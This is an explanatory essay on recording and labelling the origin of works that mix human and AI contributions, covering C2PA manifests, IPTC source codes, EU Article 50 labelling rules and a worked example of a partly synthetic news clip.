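# Provenance for Works That Mix Human and AI Contributions

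## What a composite work is and how its origin is recorded

A composite work is a published item that combines parts or edits, at least one from a person and at least one from an AI system. Examples include a news clip that cuts from phone footage to a generated street scene, a family photograph in which a model has filled in the patch where a stranger stood, and an article that a reporter drafted and a language model rewrote. The usual question of whether a person or a machine made the work has no single answer for any of these.

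Newspapers already publish many composite works. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used an automatic detector to find 17,059 articles containing AI writing. The detector classed 42.7% of them as mixed and the rest as fully AI-generated, and very few disclosed the AI use. The split depends on the detector's accuracy, but even if half of the mixed class were misjudged, thousands of mixed articles would remain. The evidence for pictures and sound is a forecast. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues expect most media to become a blend of real and synthetic material that changes over a file's life.

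### Four ways of mixing

In the simplest mixture, human and AI parts sit side by side. A video editor cuts from a real shot to a generated one, or a writer composes the opening of an article and a model continues it. Each part has a single origin, and the origin changes at some point in time or in the text. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) calls the written version "mixed-source text" and gives news co-writing as a typical case. Some of its test documents have a human-written opening continued by GPT-3, an early language model, and the switch comes at a different place in each.

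Parts of a work can also overlap in time. An editor can place a generated figure in front of a real street, or lay a synthetic voice over real traffic noise. To identify the AI part, someone then has to specify the area of the frame or the audio track, as well as the start and end times. When the editor exports the file, the layers merge into one set of pixels and one waveform, so the boundary between them survives only in the editor's project file or in a record that somebody kept.

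In a third kind of mixing, AI changes material that a person made. Photographers use models to erase objects, extend a picture past its edges or rebuild a blurred face. People also retouch generated images. *Digital Source Type*, a list of standard codes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), the news industry's standards body, separates several of these cases. "Edited using Generative AI" covers operations such as inpainting, where a model fills in a chosen area. "Human-edited media" covers changes that people make with non-generative tools, and "Algorithmically-altered media" covers sharpening or noise reduction that leaves the main content alone. The codes don't record how much was changed, so removing a speck of dust and replacing a face can both fall under "Edited using Generative AI". IPTC deliberately has no code for "deepfake", because the list describes how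 someone made a file and not what they intended.

In text, people and models may revise each other's sentences. For example, a model rephrases a reporter's sentence, the reporter restores two words and adds a clause, and the model tidies the clause. The result may contain only the reporter's facts, in the model's word order. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) classifies text by four degrees of involvement: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI-generated. At the high level, a model may reorganise the structure and expression of a human draft so long as it preserves the facts. Even where each sentence has one author, authorship can change every few sentences. Zeng and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), examined 1,445 hybrid texts and found that in almost half of them the average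 single-author run was three sentences or fewer.

### What carries the information

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the camera model, the time or the name of the software. Anyone with a free tool can rewrite ordinary metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, writes the main open standard for signed metadata, in which tampering breaks a digital signature. The signed record attached to a file is called a manifest, and the public name for a file's manifests is Content Credentials. A manifest contains assertions, which are single statements about the file ("this tool edited it"), and the names of any earlier files that went into it, called ingredients. Ingredients can have manifests of their own, so the record of a composite work can branch like a family tree. C2PA (2025) also requires every manifest to include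 a hard binding, a cryptographic hash that ties the record to the file and stops matching if the bytes it covers change. Re-encoding a file or taking a screenshot can lose the metadata because it is separate from the content, and plain text on a web page or in a chat can't carry it at all.

A watermark is an imperceptible signal in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. An encoder adds it by making small changes to the content, and a decoder reads it later, ideally even after someone has cropped or compressed the file. The signal can't hold much data. Young and colleagues note that it usually holds either some provenance information or just an identifier for looking that information up. In the second case the watermark works as a soft binding, a way to find a manifest that the file has lost. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) describes how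 a checking tool extracts the identifier from a file with no manifest, queries a repository and gets the manifest back. The European Union's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) exempts text under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because current methods often cannot mark so little text with even basic reliability.

Fingerprints and logs help identify content without adding anything to it. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a picture or sound so that a slightly altered copy gives the same code or a close one. A company stores the fingerprints of its system's outputs, and someone can later compute the fingerprint of a copy found online and search for a match. With a log, the company stores and searches the output itself, usually text. Both methods require someone to have stored the right data beforehand and to be willing to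 answer queries. Young and colleagues would reserve fingerprints for manual investigation in high-risk cases, since unrelated files can produce matching codes and a person should check each match.

Detectors work without a mark or a stored copy. They are models or statistical tests that infer origin from traces in the content, and their output is an estimate with an error rate. Many of them judge the item as a whole, which is a problem for composite works. *MixDetect* (2026) criticises text tools for this, including recent ones with a "mixed" class, because they return one class or score for the text and don't measure how much AI went into each part. Finding the AI-generated parts is a separate task called localisation.

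Public debate often treats these methods as the same thing. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, reviewed 49 American and European policy documents and found the terminology inconsistent; outside technical circles, "AI watermarking" can mean a watermark, a metadata tag or a detector. According to *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026), detection is used to judge whether AI may have contributed to a text, signed metadata to check whether the record is valid, and an author's declaration to state what AI's role was. The declaration is the only one that depends wholly on the author's honesty, but also the only one that can cover a model that suggested the story's angle and wrote none of the text.

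### Record and label, provenance and authenticity

The record is the machine-readable information about a work's origin, and the label is what a viewer or reader sees. A work can easily have one without the other, as when a clip has a full manifest that no app displays, or a caption reads "made with AI" with no record to support it. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* assigns machine-readable marking to the companies that provide generative tools and visible labelling to those who use the tools to make deepfakes or certain published texts.

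Labels also differ in how specific they are. A coarse label, such as "AI-modified", describes the whole work, while a fine label, such as "the voice at 0:12 is synthetic", describes a particular part, edit or stage. A publisher can always derive a coarse label from a detailed record, but cannot tell from "contains AI" alone where AI was used.

Provenance is a file's history: where its parts came from, what people did to them and with which tools. Authenticity is whether the content truthfully shows what happened. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a critical security analysis of C2PA, makes this distinction and stresses that C2PA supplies signals about provenance but no proof of authenticity. C2PA defines authenticity more narrowly, as a set of facts that anyone can verify cryptographically as untampered. A misleading clip can still have an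 untampered record. For example, a site could post real phone footage of a protest from two years ago with today's date in the headline, and the footage's provenance could be flawless even though the story is false. Conversely, a synthetic voice could accurately read out a statement that a minister issued in writing. Below, authenticity has its ordinary meaning, and a record of origin is at most one piece of evidence for it.

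### A 60-second clip and its article

One invented example will serve for the whole subject. A news site publishes a 60-second clip, most of it phone footage from a street, with three AI interventions:

- From second 12 to second 15 a synthetic voice speaks. Those three seconds carry the key quotation of the story.
- From second 20 to second 30 an editor has used a generative tool to paint out a sign. The affected area is 20% of the frame's width by 25% of its height.
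- From second 40 to second 48 the whole picture is a generated street scene.

A language model wrote two of the ten sentences in the article under the clip and rephrased three others from the reporter's draft. The reporter wrote the remaining five.

The clip and the article together contain all four kinds of mixing. The generated scene sits beside the phone footage, the generated voice plays over it, AI removed the sign from it, and the three rephrased sentences are the joint work of the reporter and the model. Under IPTC's codes, the phone footage is "Digital capture sampled from real life", the sign edit is "Edited using Generative AI", and the scene and the voice are "Created using Generative AI". The finished clip is "Composite including generative AI elements", which is correct but would also be correct for a clip whose only synthetic element was a jingle.

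How much of this is AI? It depends on what one counts.

| What to count | Working | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Picture time with AI anywhere in the frame | (10 + 8) ÷ 60 | 30% |
| Picture area over time | (10 × 0.05 + 8 × 1) ÷ 60 | 14.2% |
| Sound | 3 ÷ 60 | 5% |
| Running time with AI in any track | (3 + 10 + 8) ÷ 60 | 35% |
| Sentences the model wrote | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| Sentences the model wrote or rephrased | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% |

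The area figure is less than half the picture-time figure because the sign fills only 5% of the frame, so ten seconds of that edit count as much as half a second of the generated scene. The 35% is the sum of 30% and 5% because none of the three interventions overlap in time. If the voice had played over the generated scene, the total would have been 30% for the same amount of AI content.

Some definitions count the whole clip as AI-generated. Fábrega and colleagues treat media as AI-generated if it includes any direct portion of generated content, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) class content that mixes AI-generated and human-made material as synthetic.

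These figures are all correct, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the quotation is synthetic. Three seconds of artificial birdsong would score the same 5% as three seconds of an artificial witness. The change that a viewer would most want to know about has the smallest number in the table, while the generated scene, which dominates the area figure, might be harmless illustration. If the removed sign was an advertisement, hardly anyone will care, but if it gave the name of the street, its removal hides where the events took place. More precise figures wouldn't help, because what matters is what each part does in the story.

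### Four positions

People who work on the problem pull in four directions. On this clip they would do the following:

- Put one label on the whole work, such as "contains AI-generated material", because a single statement is easy to understand and easy to enforce.
- Record every part and every edit, with its time span and its area of the frame, because nobody can later recover a history that no one wrote down.
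- Keep that full record but show the public only a short summary, which a fixed rule derives from the details.
- Name the publisher who answers for the clip and label only what misleads, which here means the voice and possibly the missing sign.

People disagree partly about whether a label should tell viewers that a machine was involved or warn them that they may be deceived. The other disagreements are about facts. A detailed record is of little use if it disappears when someone edits or posts the clip, or if a forger can sign a false one. It also has to help investigators more than a detector alone would when they examine a composite video, and it has to handle sentences that two authors wrote together. Readers and creators have to respond sensibly to the labels, whether coarse or fine.

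## The case for one label on the whole work

A single label on the whole work, such as "contains AI-generated material", would be the same on the 60-second clip whether AI had supplied three seconds or fifty. Supporters can admit that the label isn't very informative. They argue that it's the most a regulator can get thousands of publishers to do properly.

A single label is quicker to read and easier to check than a list of edits. Someone scrolling through a feed gives a clip a few seconds, which is enough time to read a word in the corner of the picture but not a list of edits. A regulator or platform can see at once whether a label is there, but checking a list of edits would require the editor's project file, which only the publisher has.

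A single statement also avoids arguments about quantity. The AI share of the clip and its article ranges from 5% to 50% depending on what one counts, so a rule like "label anything more than a quarter AI" would lead to disputes over the counting method. Every method gives the same answer to whether the work contains any AI contribution.

Publishers can also evade a threshold by padding the work. Suppose the law required a label once AI appeared in more than 25% of a video's running time. AI appears in 35% of the clip, or 21 of its 60 seconds. If the site adds 25 seconds of ordinary phone footage, the figure drops to 24.7% and the site no longer has to label the clip, although the synthetic quotation hasn't changed. If the law instead required labels on individual parts, a publisher could split one serious alteration into several small ones and describe each harmlessly ("audio repaired", "background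 cleaned up"). Neither trick works if the law requires a label whenever anyone used AI.

The rule needs an exception because phones sharpen and denoise pictures automatically, and a label on everything would be uninformative. The European Union has put a similar rule into law, and most of the difficulty is in the exception.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, separates machine-readable marking from visible labelling. Under the Act, companies that put AI systems on the market are "providers", and organisations that use them professionally are "deployers". Deployers must label deep fakes and AI text on matters of public interest, except text that someone has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

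For the clip, the makers of the voice generator, the removal tool and the video generator are providers, and the news site is the deployer. The editor who used the tools has no separate duty. Nor does a social network that only hosts the clip, although the European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve the marks in its July 2026 guidelines on Article 50. Those guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

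Neither duty requires much detail. A provider's mark has to show that AI generated or manipulated the content, and the Commission states that providers needn't keep a full chain of origins and modifications. The publisher's label has to be noticeable without special tools or extra clicks, so a notice in a menu or in the terms of use doesn't count. Where viewers are likely to join a video partway through, a single notice at the start isn't enough.

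The Commission counts mixed material as synthetic, so the marking duty covers it. The guidelines set no minimum share of synthetic content. In a video, both the picture and the sound must carry marks. This matters for seconds 12 to 15 of the clip, where only the voice is synthetic.

The publisher's duty is narrower because it depends on the definition of a deep fake, which is AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so an invented witness or a realistic but fictional street qualifies. Content can meet the definition even if the publisher doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Audiences expect news reports to show real events, so the clip's synthetic voice almost certainly meets the definition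 and the generated scene probably does too. Either one is enough to require a label.

### The line at "standard editing"

The law exempts AI tools from the marking duty in so far as they assist with standard editing, or don't substantially alter the material or its meaning. The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. An edit goes beyond that once it changes the content's meaning, style or intent in a material way. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

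| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Grammar correction, light polishing, translation | Summaries, and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye, blurring faces, deleting backgrounds | Removing, replacing or inserting objects or people so that the meaning changes |
| Noise reduction, minor colour correction, levelling a horizon | Extreme changes of light or colour that alter the message |
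| Turning a black-and-white picture into a colour one | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice, or realistic video of events that didn't happen |

Deleting a background is on the left and removing an object is on the right, though the software does nearly the same job in both cases. The difference is how the removal changes what the clip conveys. A removal tool receives a frame and a selected area, so it cannot determine whether the sign in the clip was a shampoo advertisement or a street name. The Commission says that substantial alteration needs case-by-case assessment, which is hard to automate. A provider worried about a fine has a reason to mark every removal, since Article 50 does not forbid marking more than the law requires.

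The news site faces the same question but can answer it more easily. According to the guidelines, editing out a passer-by may be too minor to make a picture a deep fake, but substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic images, beyond ordinary editorial practice, may matter a good deal. So painting out the street name would probably call for a label, and painting out the advertisement probably wouldn't.

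The claim that a single label leaves little to dispute is only partly true. The EU rule replaces disputes about percentages with disputes about meaning. These are less common because the publisher only has to judge the most serious edit in the work, and a dispute arises only when that edit is borderline. For the clip, the voice alone is enough to decide the label, so nobody needs to rule on the sign.

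### How the code of practice dealt with degree

Independent experts drafted the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which contains the details of marking and labelling. They changed their minds more than once about how to treat the degree of AI involvement.

The first draft, from December 2025, sorted content into two classes. The law firm Ashurst summarised "fully AI-generated" as content a system produces autonomously, with no authentic human-authored input, and "AI-assisted" as anything that combines human and AI involvement. Freshfields, another law firm, reported that the examples of AI-assisted content included beauty filters and removing objects from photographs. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) also mentioned face and voice replacement, so a beauty filter and a face swap would have put content in the same class.

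The second draft, which the European Commission published on 5 March 2026, dropped the two classes. The Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) described the taxonomy as "completely removed", in a revision meant to give signatories more flexibility and reduce their compliance burden. These are reasons of convenience, and the Commission did not argue in the announcement that the distinction itself was wrong.

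Degree returned in the final text of 10 June 2026, but as optional wording. Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a visible label must include only the capital letters "AI", or the equivalent in a national language where the law requires it. The drafters encourage signatories to add whether AI generated or modified the content and, in a second layer that opens on request, what it changed. The three free icons are a basic "AI", an "AI generated" and an "AI modified". The versions with words came out of user tests in which people understood them better. National bodies can translate the icons, and AKOS's *A set of icons in the Slovenian language for labelling content* provides a Slovenian set.

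The extra word is optional, even though people understand the label better with it. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) reports a suggestion from the law firm Bird & Bird that copyright may have played a part. "Generated" can imply that a work has no human author, and copyright doesn't protect such works, so a compulsory choice between "generated" and "modified" could have made some publishers lose their rights. This is the firm's guess about the Commission's motives, but the incentive it describes is real, and a publisher with a choice will prefer "modified".

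The drafters took a similar approach to machine-readable marking. They encourage providers to record the name of the AI system, the company behind it, a timestamp and, for manipulated content, the type of operation, such as object removal. When a system has carried out several operations, they recommend encoding them all in a single metadata marker "to limit complexity and reduce burden".

One marker can still list several operations, so the advice doesn't force a provider to discard information. It also covers only what a single system did, and the code separately commits signatories to keep recognisable metadata already on the files they process, where technically feasible. If three companies' tools worked on the clip, three sets of marks could in principle survive. But if the site used one all-purpose editing suite, the result could be a single marker reading "object removal, speech synthesis,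 scene generation", with nothing to show that the speech was at second 12. The code doesn't call for time spans or areas of the frame. It allows detection tools to report which parts AI changed, but this too is optional.

### What has applied since August, and who has signed

The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, so old and new systems now have the same obligation. Deep fakes made before August do not need a label. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

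The Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed it the next day, according to the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão (2026). As a result, authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while everyone else has to show by other means that their methods satisfy the law and can expect more requests for information.

On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers, 219 had signed the part for deployers, and 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on the providers' list. Adobe, Midjourney and xAI are not, and Adobe's absence is notable because many people retouch photographs with its software. Marketing agencies, consultancies and small technology firms make up much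 of the deployers' list. It includes some news publishers, among them the Lithuanian sites 15min and Delfi and several Greek ones, but not Reuters or Agence France-Presse.

Signing up 219 deployers is decent coverage for a scheme a few months old, and it's hard to imagine that many agreeing to document every edit. This is evidence that organisations will adopt a single label. However, signing is only a promise to label, and the number of signatures doesn't tell us how many deep fakes carry the icon.

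### The retouched photograph

The obvious objection is that one label treats a retouched photograph like a fabricated one. Meta ran into exactly this problem in 2024.

In April of that year Monika Bickert, then the company's vice-president of content policy, announced that Meta would put "Made with AI" on images, video and audio if the uploader declared AI use or the file carried an industry-standard signal of it. Labelling began in May, and photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his picture of a basketball game. He suspected that Adobe's cropping tool, and the way it made him save the file, had triggered it. Others got the label after using Photoshop's generative tools for tiny repairs.

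Meta changed the label to "AI info" on 1 July. It explained that minor changes, such as those from retouching tools, had left signals in files that triggered the label, which didn't match what people expected "Made with AI" to mean. In September 2024 it kept the visible label on posts it detected as AI-generated, but moved the label into the post's menu for posts that AI tools had only edited. A retouched photograph could still carry the label, but most people would never see it.

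A defender of the single label can fairly blame the wording. The metadata recorded that a generative tool had been used on the file, but Meta's label described how the whole picture was made. "Contains AI edits" would have been true, though photographers might still have objected. A news photographer who has removed a speck of dust doesn't want any AI label next to the picture, however accurate, because viewers won't assume the edit was so minor.

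The EU's exception is a better answer, at least in principle. Minor cropping and the removal of dust spots are on the Commission's list of edits that need no mark, so a tool that followed the list would not have sent Meta a signal about them. But the exception works only if providers mark selectively, and the threat of a fine discourages that.

Meta's own solution also has a drawback. A face swap made with an editing tool counts as an edit, so under the September rule its label would go into the menu beside those of the retouched portraits. Meta had reserved the right to put a more prominent label on content that carried a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. That would catch the worst face swaps, but someone would have to judge each case, which a single label would make unnecessary. The menu label also doesn't fulfill a European publisher's own duty to disclose.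 Disclosure hidden in layers of menus fails the Commission's test, so the news site has to put its icon on the clip itself or somewhere equally visible.

### Would two or three grades be enough?

Supporters of coarse labels usually reply that a couple of grades would solve most of this problem. If labels separated what AI generated from what AI modified, and trivial edits went unlabelled, the retouched portrait would no longer get the same label as the invented riot. The EU's three icons roughly follow this scheme, so the clip is a reasonable test of it.

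The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* reserves "AI generated" for works with no human-created elements and no human editorial control beyond the prompt. This icon is wrong for the clip, which is mostly phone footage. "AI modified" is for human-made material that AI has partly changed, turning it into a deep fake. It fits the voice laid over real footage, and the missing sign if the sign mattered. It's slightly odd for the eight-second street scene, which had no original footage to modify, but it's the best of the three icons for the clip as a whole.

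The site puts "AI modified" in the top right corner, and a viewer learns that the work contains some human material and that AI changed something, but not that the key quotation is synthetic. The icon would be the same if the voice were genuine and the only alteration were the removal of a street name. The Commission's own examples show how wide the "modified" grade is. It covers both a photograph in which someone has swapped a face for a politician's and a photograph of an empty flat that AI has filled with furniture.

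The code's drafters reply that the label was never meant to rate trustworthiness. They describe it as a way to inform people about artificial origin or the role of AI in changing the content. "AI modified" does that, but it doesn't much help a viewer decide whether to believe the quotation.

Grades also bring back the gaming that a single label was meant to prevent. Because "AI generated" requires that a work have no human-created elements, someone with an entirely synthetic video could add one second of real footage and claim the milder icon. A plain "contains AI" label would apply with or without the added footage.

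The code does permit a better label for the clip. For a video that is only partly a deep fake, the drafters encourage signatories to show the icon during that part where possible, and the Commission's page suggests combining the basic icon with the site's own words, such as "voices generated with" followed by "AI". If "voice generated with AI" appeared on screen from second 12 to second 15, the viewer would know which words were synthetic, which is what she most needs to know, but the site would then be using a fine-grained label. The rules also allow the site to show only the letters "AI" at the start and at intervals, and a site that wanted the quotation to pass as real would presumably do that.

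## The case for recording every part and every edit

The news site can show "voice generated with AI" on screen from second 12 to second 15 only if someone knows which seconds contain the generated voice. The editing software's timeline has the start and end points, but they are lost on export unless the software writes them into a record.

The first argument for detailed records is that noting an edit as it happens takes almost no effort, while reconstructing it a year later may be impossible.

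A detailed record is also fairer to the people involved. Thirty-nine of the clip's 60 seconds contain no AI, and the reporter wrote half of the article alone, but an "AI modified" icon applies to that work too. Photographers objected to Meta's label for a similar reason. If every edit has its own entry, the site can attribute the missing sign to a removal tool without labeling the rest of the footage as AI-modified. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) makes this argument for its own standard, noting that each action can have its own AI indicator, so one file can separate a human original from a later AI-assisted edit.

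Detailed records can help answer questions nobody has thought of yet, and I expect defenders of a coarse label to find this argument the hardest to answer. Suppose a company discovers that one version of its voice generator sometimes dropped the word "not". An archive that recorded the tool, the version and the time span could list every affected clip and the second at which to start listening, while an archive that only marked clips "AI" would have to check them all. Or suppose the editor removed the sign because it was ugly, and two years later a court wants to know which street the clip shows. Under the EU rules, someone has to decide before publication whether removing the sign changes the clip's meaning. Recording every edit requires no such judgement, and the record is still available when someone needs it.

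Recording every part and edit also ends the argument about percentages, because anyone can calculate all four AI shares of the clip, or a new one, from the time spans and the area of the sign.

All of this assumes that the record survives posting and that its entries are true, which are separate questions.

### How software builds a manifest

C2PA has the most developed standard for such records. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the editing software builds a manifest in four steps:

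1. It writes the assertions, for example that a tool cropped the picture.
2. It computes the hard binding, a hash of the file, and stores this as another assertion. The hash skips the bytes that the manifest itself takes up, since a file can't contain a hash of itself.
3. It lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a structure called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key.

If someone later changes "synthetic voice" to "real voice" in an assertion, the hash in the claim no longer matches. If they correct the hash, the signature fails. If they alter a frame of the video, the hard binding fails. These checks don't prevent anyone from writing a false assertion before signing.

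The signer, usually the company that made the software, doesn't vouch for every statement equally. The Content Authenticity Initiative's developer guide, *Writing assertions and actions*, separates "created" assertions from "gathered" ones, which the software includes without attributing them to the signer. Information that a person typed in is one example of a gathered assertion. So an editor's note that the sign was an advertisement would be protected from later tampering, but the signer wouldn't be vouching for it.

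The standard does less to credit people than the fairness argument implies. Early versions had a field for the people who carried out an action, but version 2.0 removed it, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials*. To name a photographer, a tool now needs a separate specification, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), which lets people prove control of a digital identity and attach their role to the file.

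### How manifests form a chain

Every ordinary manifest begins with one of two actions and can't contain both. "Created" means the file is new, whether a camera captured it, a model generated it or an editor started a blank project. "Opened" means the software started from an existing file.

Earlier files enter the record as ingredients, and each ingredient has one of three relations to the new file:

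- **parentOf**: the file that someone opened and changed. An "opened" action has to point to exactly one parent.
- **componentOf**: a file that someone put into the work, such as a picture on a layer or a sound under a video. It needs a "placed" action.
- **inputTo**: material that went into a computation, such as a prompt or a reference image for a model. It needs no action of its own.

Suppose the phone that filmed the street writes a manifest. When the editor exports the clip, the editing software copies that manifest into the new file and adds a second one, which lists the phone footage as its parent and stores a hash of the phone's manifest. If the site then re-encodes the clip for the web with software that supports the standard, that software adds a third. The finished file then contains all three, and the last is the active manifest, whose hard binding must match the file.

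The software that checks the record, called a validator, starts at the active manifest and follows the pointers back. It can check the signatures and assertions in earlier manifests, but not the hard bindings, because it doesn't have the earlier files. So it can confirm that someone signed a record for some phone video and that nobody has altered the record since. It can't compare the clip with the original frames, which the news site stored elsewhere.

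The chain can also have gaps, which C2PA treats in different ways. If an ingredient points to a manifest that is missing or whose hash doesn't match, the validator reports a failure. If the ingredient has no pointer, the validator only records an informational code, "ingredient.unknownProvenance", and it omits this code when the ingredient is a prompt or another input to a computation.

This rule is sensible because most files have no manifest, and a standard that rejected them would be useless. But if a passer-by filmed the street on an old phone, the clip's chain begins at the editing software and the clip still passes validation. The record then describes the three AI edits in detail but has no information on whether the other footage came from a camera at all. An app that shows a tick for "valid" and ignores informational codes would hide that gap from the viewer.

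### Source types, and where C2PA's own examples disagree

An action or an ingredient can have a source type, which is normally one of the IPTC codes. C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (30 July 2026) explains how to apply them. "Created using Generative AI" is for an item that a model made without existing media as its main input. "Edited using Generative AI" is for an item that a model augmented, corrected or enhanced. "Composite including generative AI elements" is for a mix with at least one generated element.

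Two of the definitions overlap. The white paper illustrates the "edited" code with a human photograph combined with AI-generated imagery, which is also a composite with a generated element. There is a bigger problem with what the codes describe. The definitions of the three AI codes are about the whole file, but the field often sits on a single action. A developer has to guess whether the code on an action classifies the file as it stands afterwards or only what that action contributed. The examples in the white paper don't settle it:

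| Example | Code it gets | Right for the whole file? | Right for the action alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model enhances an existing picture | Created using Generative AI | No | No |
| An editor places a generated picture in an existing one | Created using Generative AI | No | Yes |
| A model removes a tree from a picture | Edited using Generative AI | Yes | Yes |
| A model writes three paragraphs of a document | Edited using Generative AI | Yes | Doubtful |
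| A person edits a generated picture | Human-edited media | No | Yes |

Applying the code to the action alone comes closest to fitting the examples. Even the document example is defensible, because the generated paragraphs summarize the existing text and so have it as their input. But the enhancement example doesn't fit either reading. It's also the most worrying of the five, because the standard reserves the action "enhanced" for changes like noise reduction and sharpening. A developer who copied the examples would record a denoised photograph as "Created using Generative AI" and a photograph with a tree removed as merely "Edited". An app that based its label on those codes would repeat Meta's 2024 mistake.

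The last row has the opposite danger. An app that read only the most recent action would describe a wholly synthetic picture as human-edited.

The white paper is guidance, and the technical specification overrides it, so a later edition could fix the examples without changing the standard. Until then, the safest approach is to treat each code as describing one action and to classify the whole file by going through the entire chain. The clip can only be classified this way, because an "opened" action needs no source type, so the clip's manifest can be complete without any code for the clip as a whole.

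### Where in the file an edit took place

An action can have a field called "changes", which lists the regions that it affected. There are five kinds:

- Spatial: a rectangle, circle or polygon, measured in pixels or in percent of the frame.
- Temporal: a start and an end, counted from the beginning of the file or given as clock time.
- Frame: a run of frames, or of pages in a document.
- Textual: a passage, located by its place in the document's structure and, if needed, by character.
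- Track: one track of a video or sound file, such as the audio. The specification calls this kind "identified".

A tool can combine different kinds of region, so a face swap can have both a time span and a rectangle. The "identified" kind also accepts terms from outside vocabularies. One example in the 2026 specification uses "set of eyeballs", from an anatomy database, to mark an edit that runs through an entire video, with the description "made sure he looks like he was sleeping during the entire meeting".

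The same specification explicitly leaves undefined how software should use a combination of ranges. A player could reasonably draw a box around the missing sign from second 20 to second 30, but a carelessly written one could draw it for the whole minute.

Later edits can also shift the parts a manifest describes. Suppose another site cuts the first ten seconds of the clip. The synthetic voice now speaks from second 2 to second 5, but the older manifest still places it at 12 to 15, which was correct for the older file. The new manifest can record the cut as a "trimmed" action, but finding the voice still requires doing the subtraction or using software that does it. Cropping the picture for a vertical screen creates the same problem for rectangles. Percentages help when someone resizes a picture, which is why the white paper prefers them there, but not when someone crops it.

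### The AI-disclosure assertion

A source type can show that a model was involved, but not which model or how much a person directed it. C2PA has a separate AI-disclosure assertion for these details, which must include the type of model. The model's name, an identifier for it, a scientific field and the level of human oversight are optional. An action or an ingredient has to refer to each disclosure, so a clip that used three models can have three disclosures.

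The oversight field is the closest the standard comes to recording the division of labour in a mixed work. The value in the white paper's example is "prompt_guided". For the synthetic voice, this would be accurate whether the editor typed the words for the generator to speak or typed "a witness describes the protest" and let the model invent the quotation. The prompt distinguishes the two cases, and a tool can store it as an "inputTo" ingredient. The white paper calls the full set of prompts, reference images and settings the "generation recipe", and warns that it can contain personal information.

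### The manifest for the clip

Here is the clip's record in simplified form, with plain words in place of hashes and links. The position of the sign is invented.

```
{
  "ingredients": {
    "A": { "title": "phone footage",
           "relation": "parentOf",
           "manifest": "link to the phone's manifest" },
    "B": { "title": "generated street scene",
           "relation": "componentOf",
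           "source type": "Created using Generative AI" }
  },
  "actions": [
    { "action": "opened", "ingredient": "A" },

    { "action": "dubbed", "tool": "voice generator",
      "source type": "Created using Generative AI",
      "changes": { "time": "12 s to 15 s", "track": "audio" },
      "description": "synthetic voice speaks the quotation" },

    { "action": "edited", "tool": "removal tool",
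      "source type": "Edited using Generative AI",
      "changes": { "time": "20 s to 30 s",
                   "rectangle": { "left": "60%", "top": "10%",
                                  "width": "20%", "height": "25%" } },
      "description": "sign painted out" },

    { "action": "placed", "ingredient": "B",
      "changes": { "time": "40 s to 48 s" } }
  ],
  "all actions included": true,
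  "hard binding": "hash of the finished video",
  "claim": "list of the assertions above, with a hash of each",
  "signature": "signature over the claim"
}
```

The generated scene has a source type and no link to a manifest, because in this version the video generator didn't supply a manifest. If it had, the link would replace the source type, since the standard forbids both on the same ingredient.

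The editor could also have started with a blank project, as many video editors do. The first action would then be "created", with a source type for an empty file, and the phone footage and the generated scene would both be placed components. The finished video would be identical, but the record would make it less obvious that real footage is the base of the clip and the generated scene an addition.

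The manifest also doesn't contain the removed sign. It locates the edit in time and in the frame, but the words on the sign are only in the original footage or in a description the editor chose to type. The white paper's example of good practice includes such a description, which says that the removed object was a tree.

### What a tool may leave out

Almost all of the detail above is optional. This shorter manifest would be valid for the same clip:

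```
{
  "ingredients": {
    "A": { "title": "phone footage", "relation": "parentOf" }
  },
  "actions": [
    { "action": "opened", "ingredient": "A" },
    { "action": "edited",
      "source type": "Edited using Generative AI" }
  ],
  "hard binding": "hash of the finished video",
  "claim": "list of the assertions above, with a hash of each",
  "signature": "signature over the claim"
}
```

Without the regions and the line "all actions included", the record conveys about as much as the "AI modified" icon. C2PA allows the regions to be left out because some tools don't work within clear boundaries, and the affected area then counts as undefined. Without the "all actions included" line, a reader may assume that other edits took place, so a missing entry doesn't show that an edit wasn't made. Even a full list may not show the sequence of edits, because the order of entries after the opening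 action has no meaning, and the time of each edit is optional and unverified.

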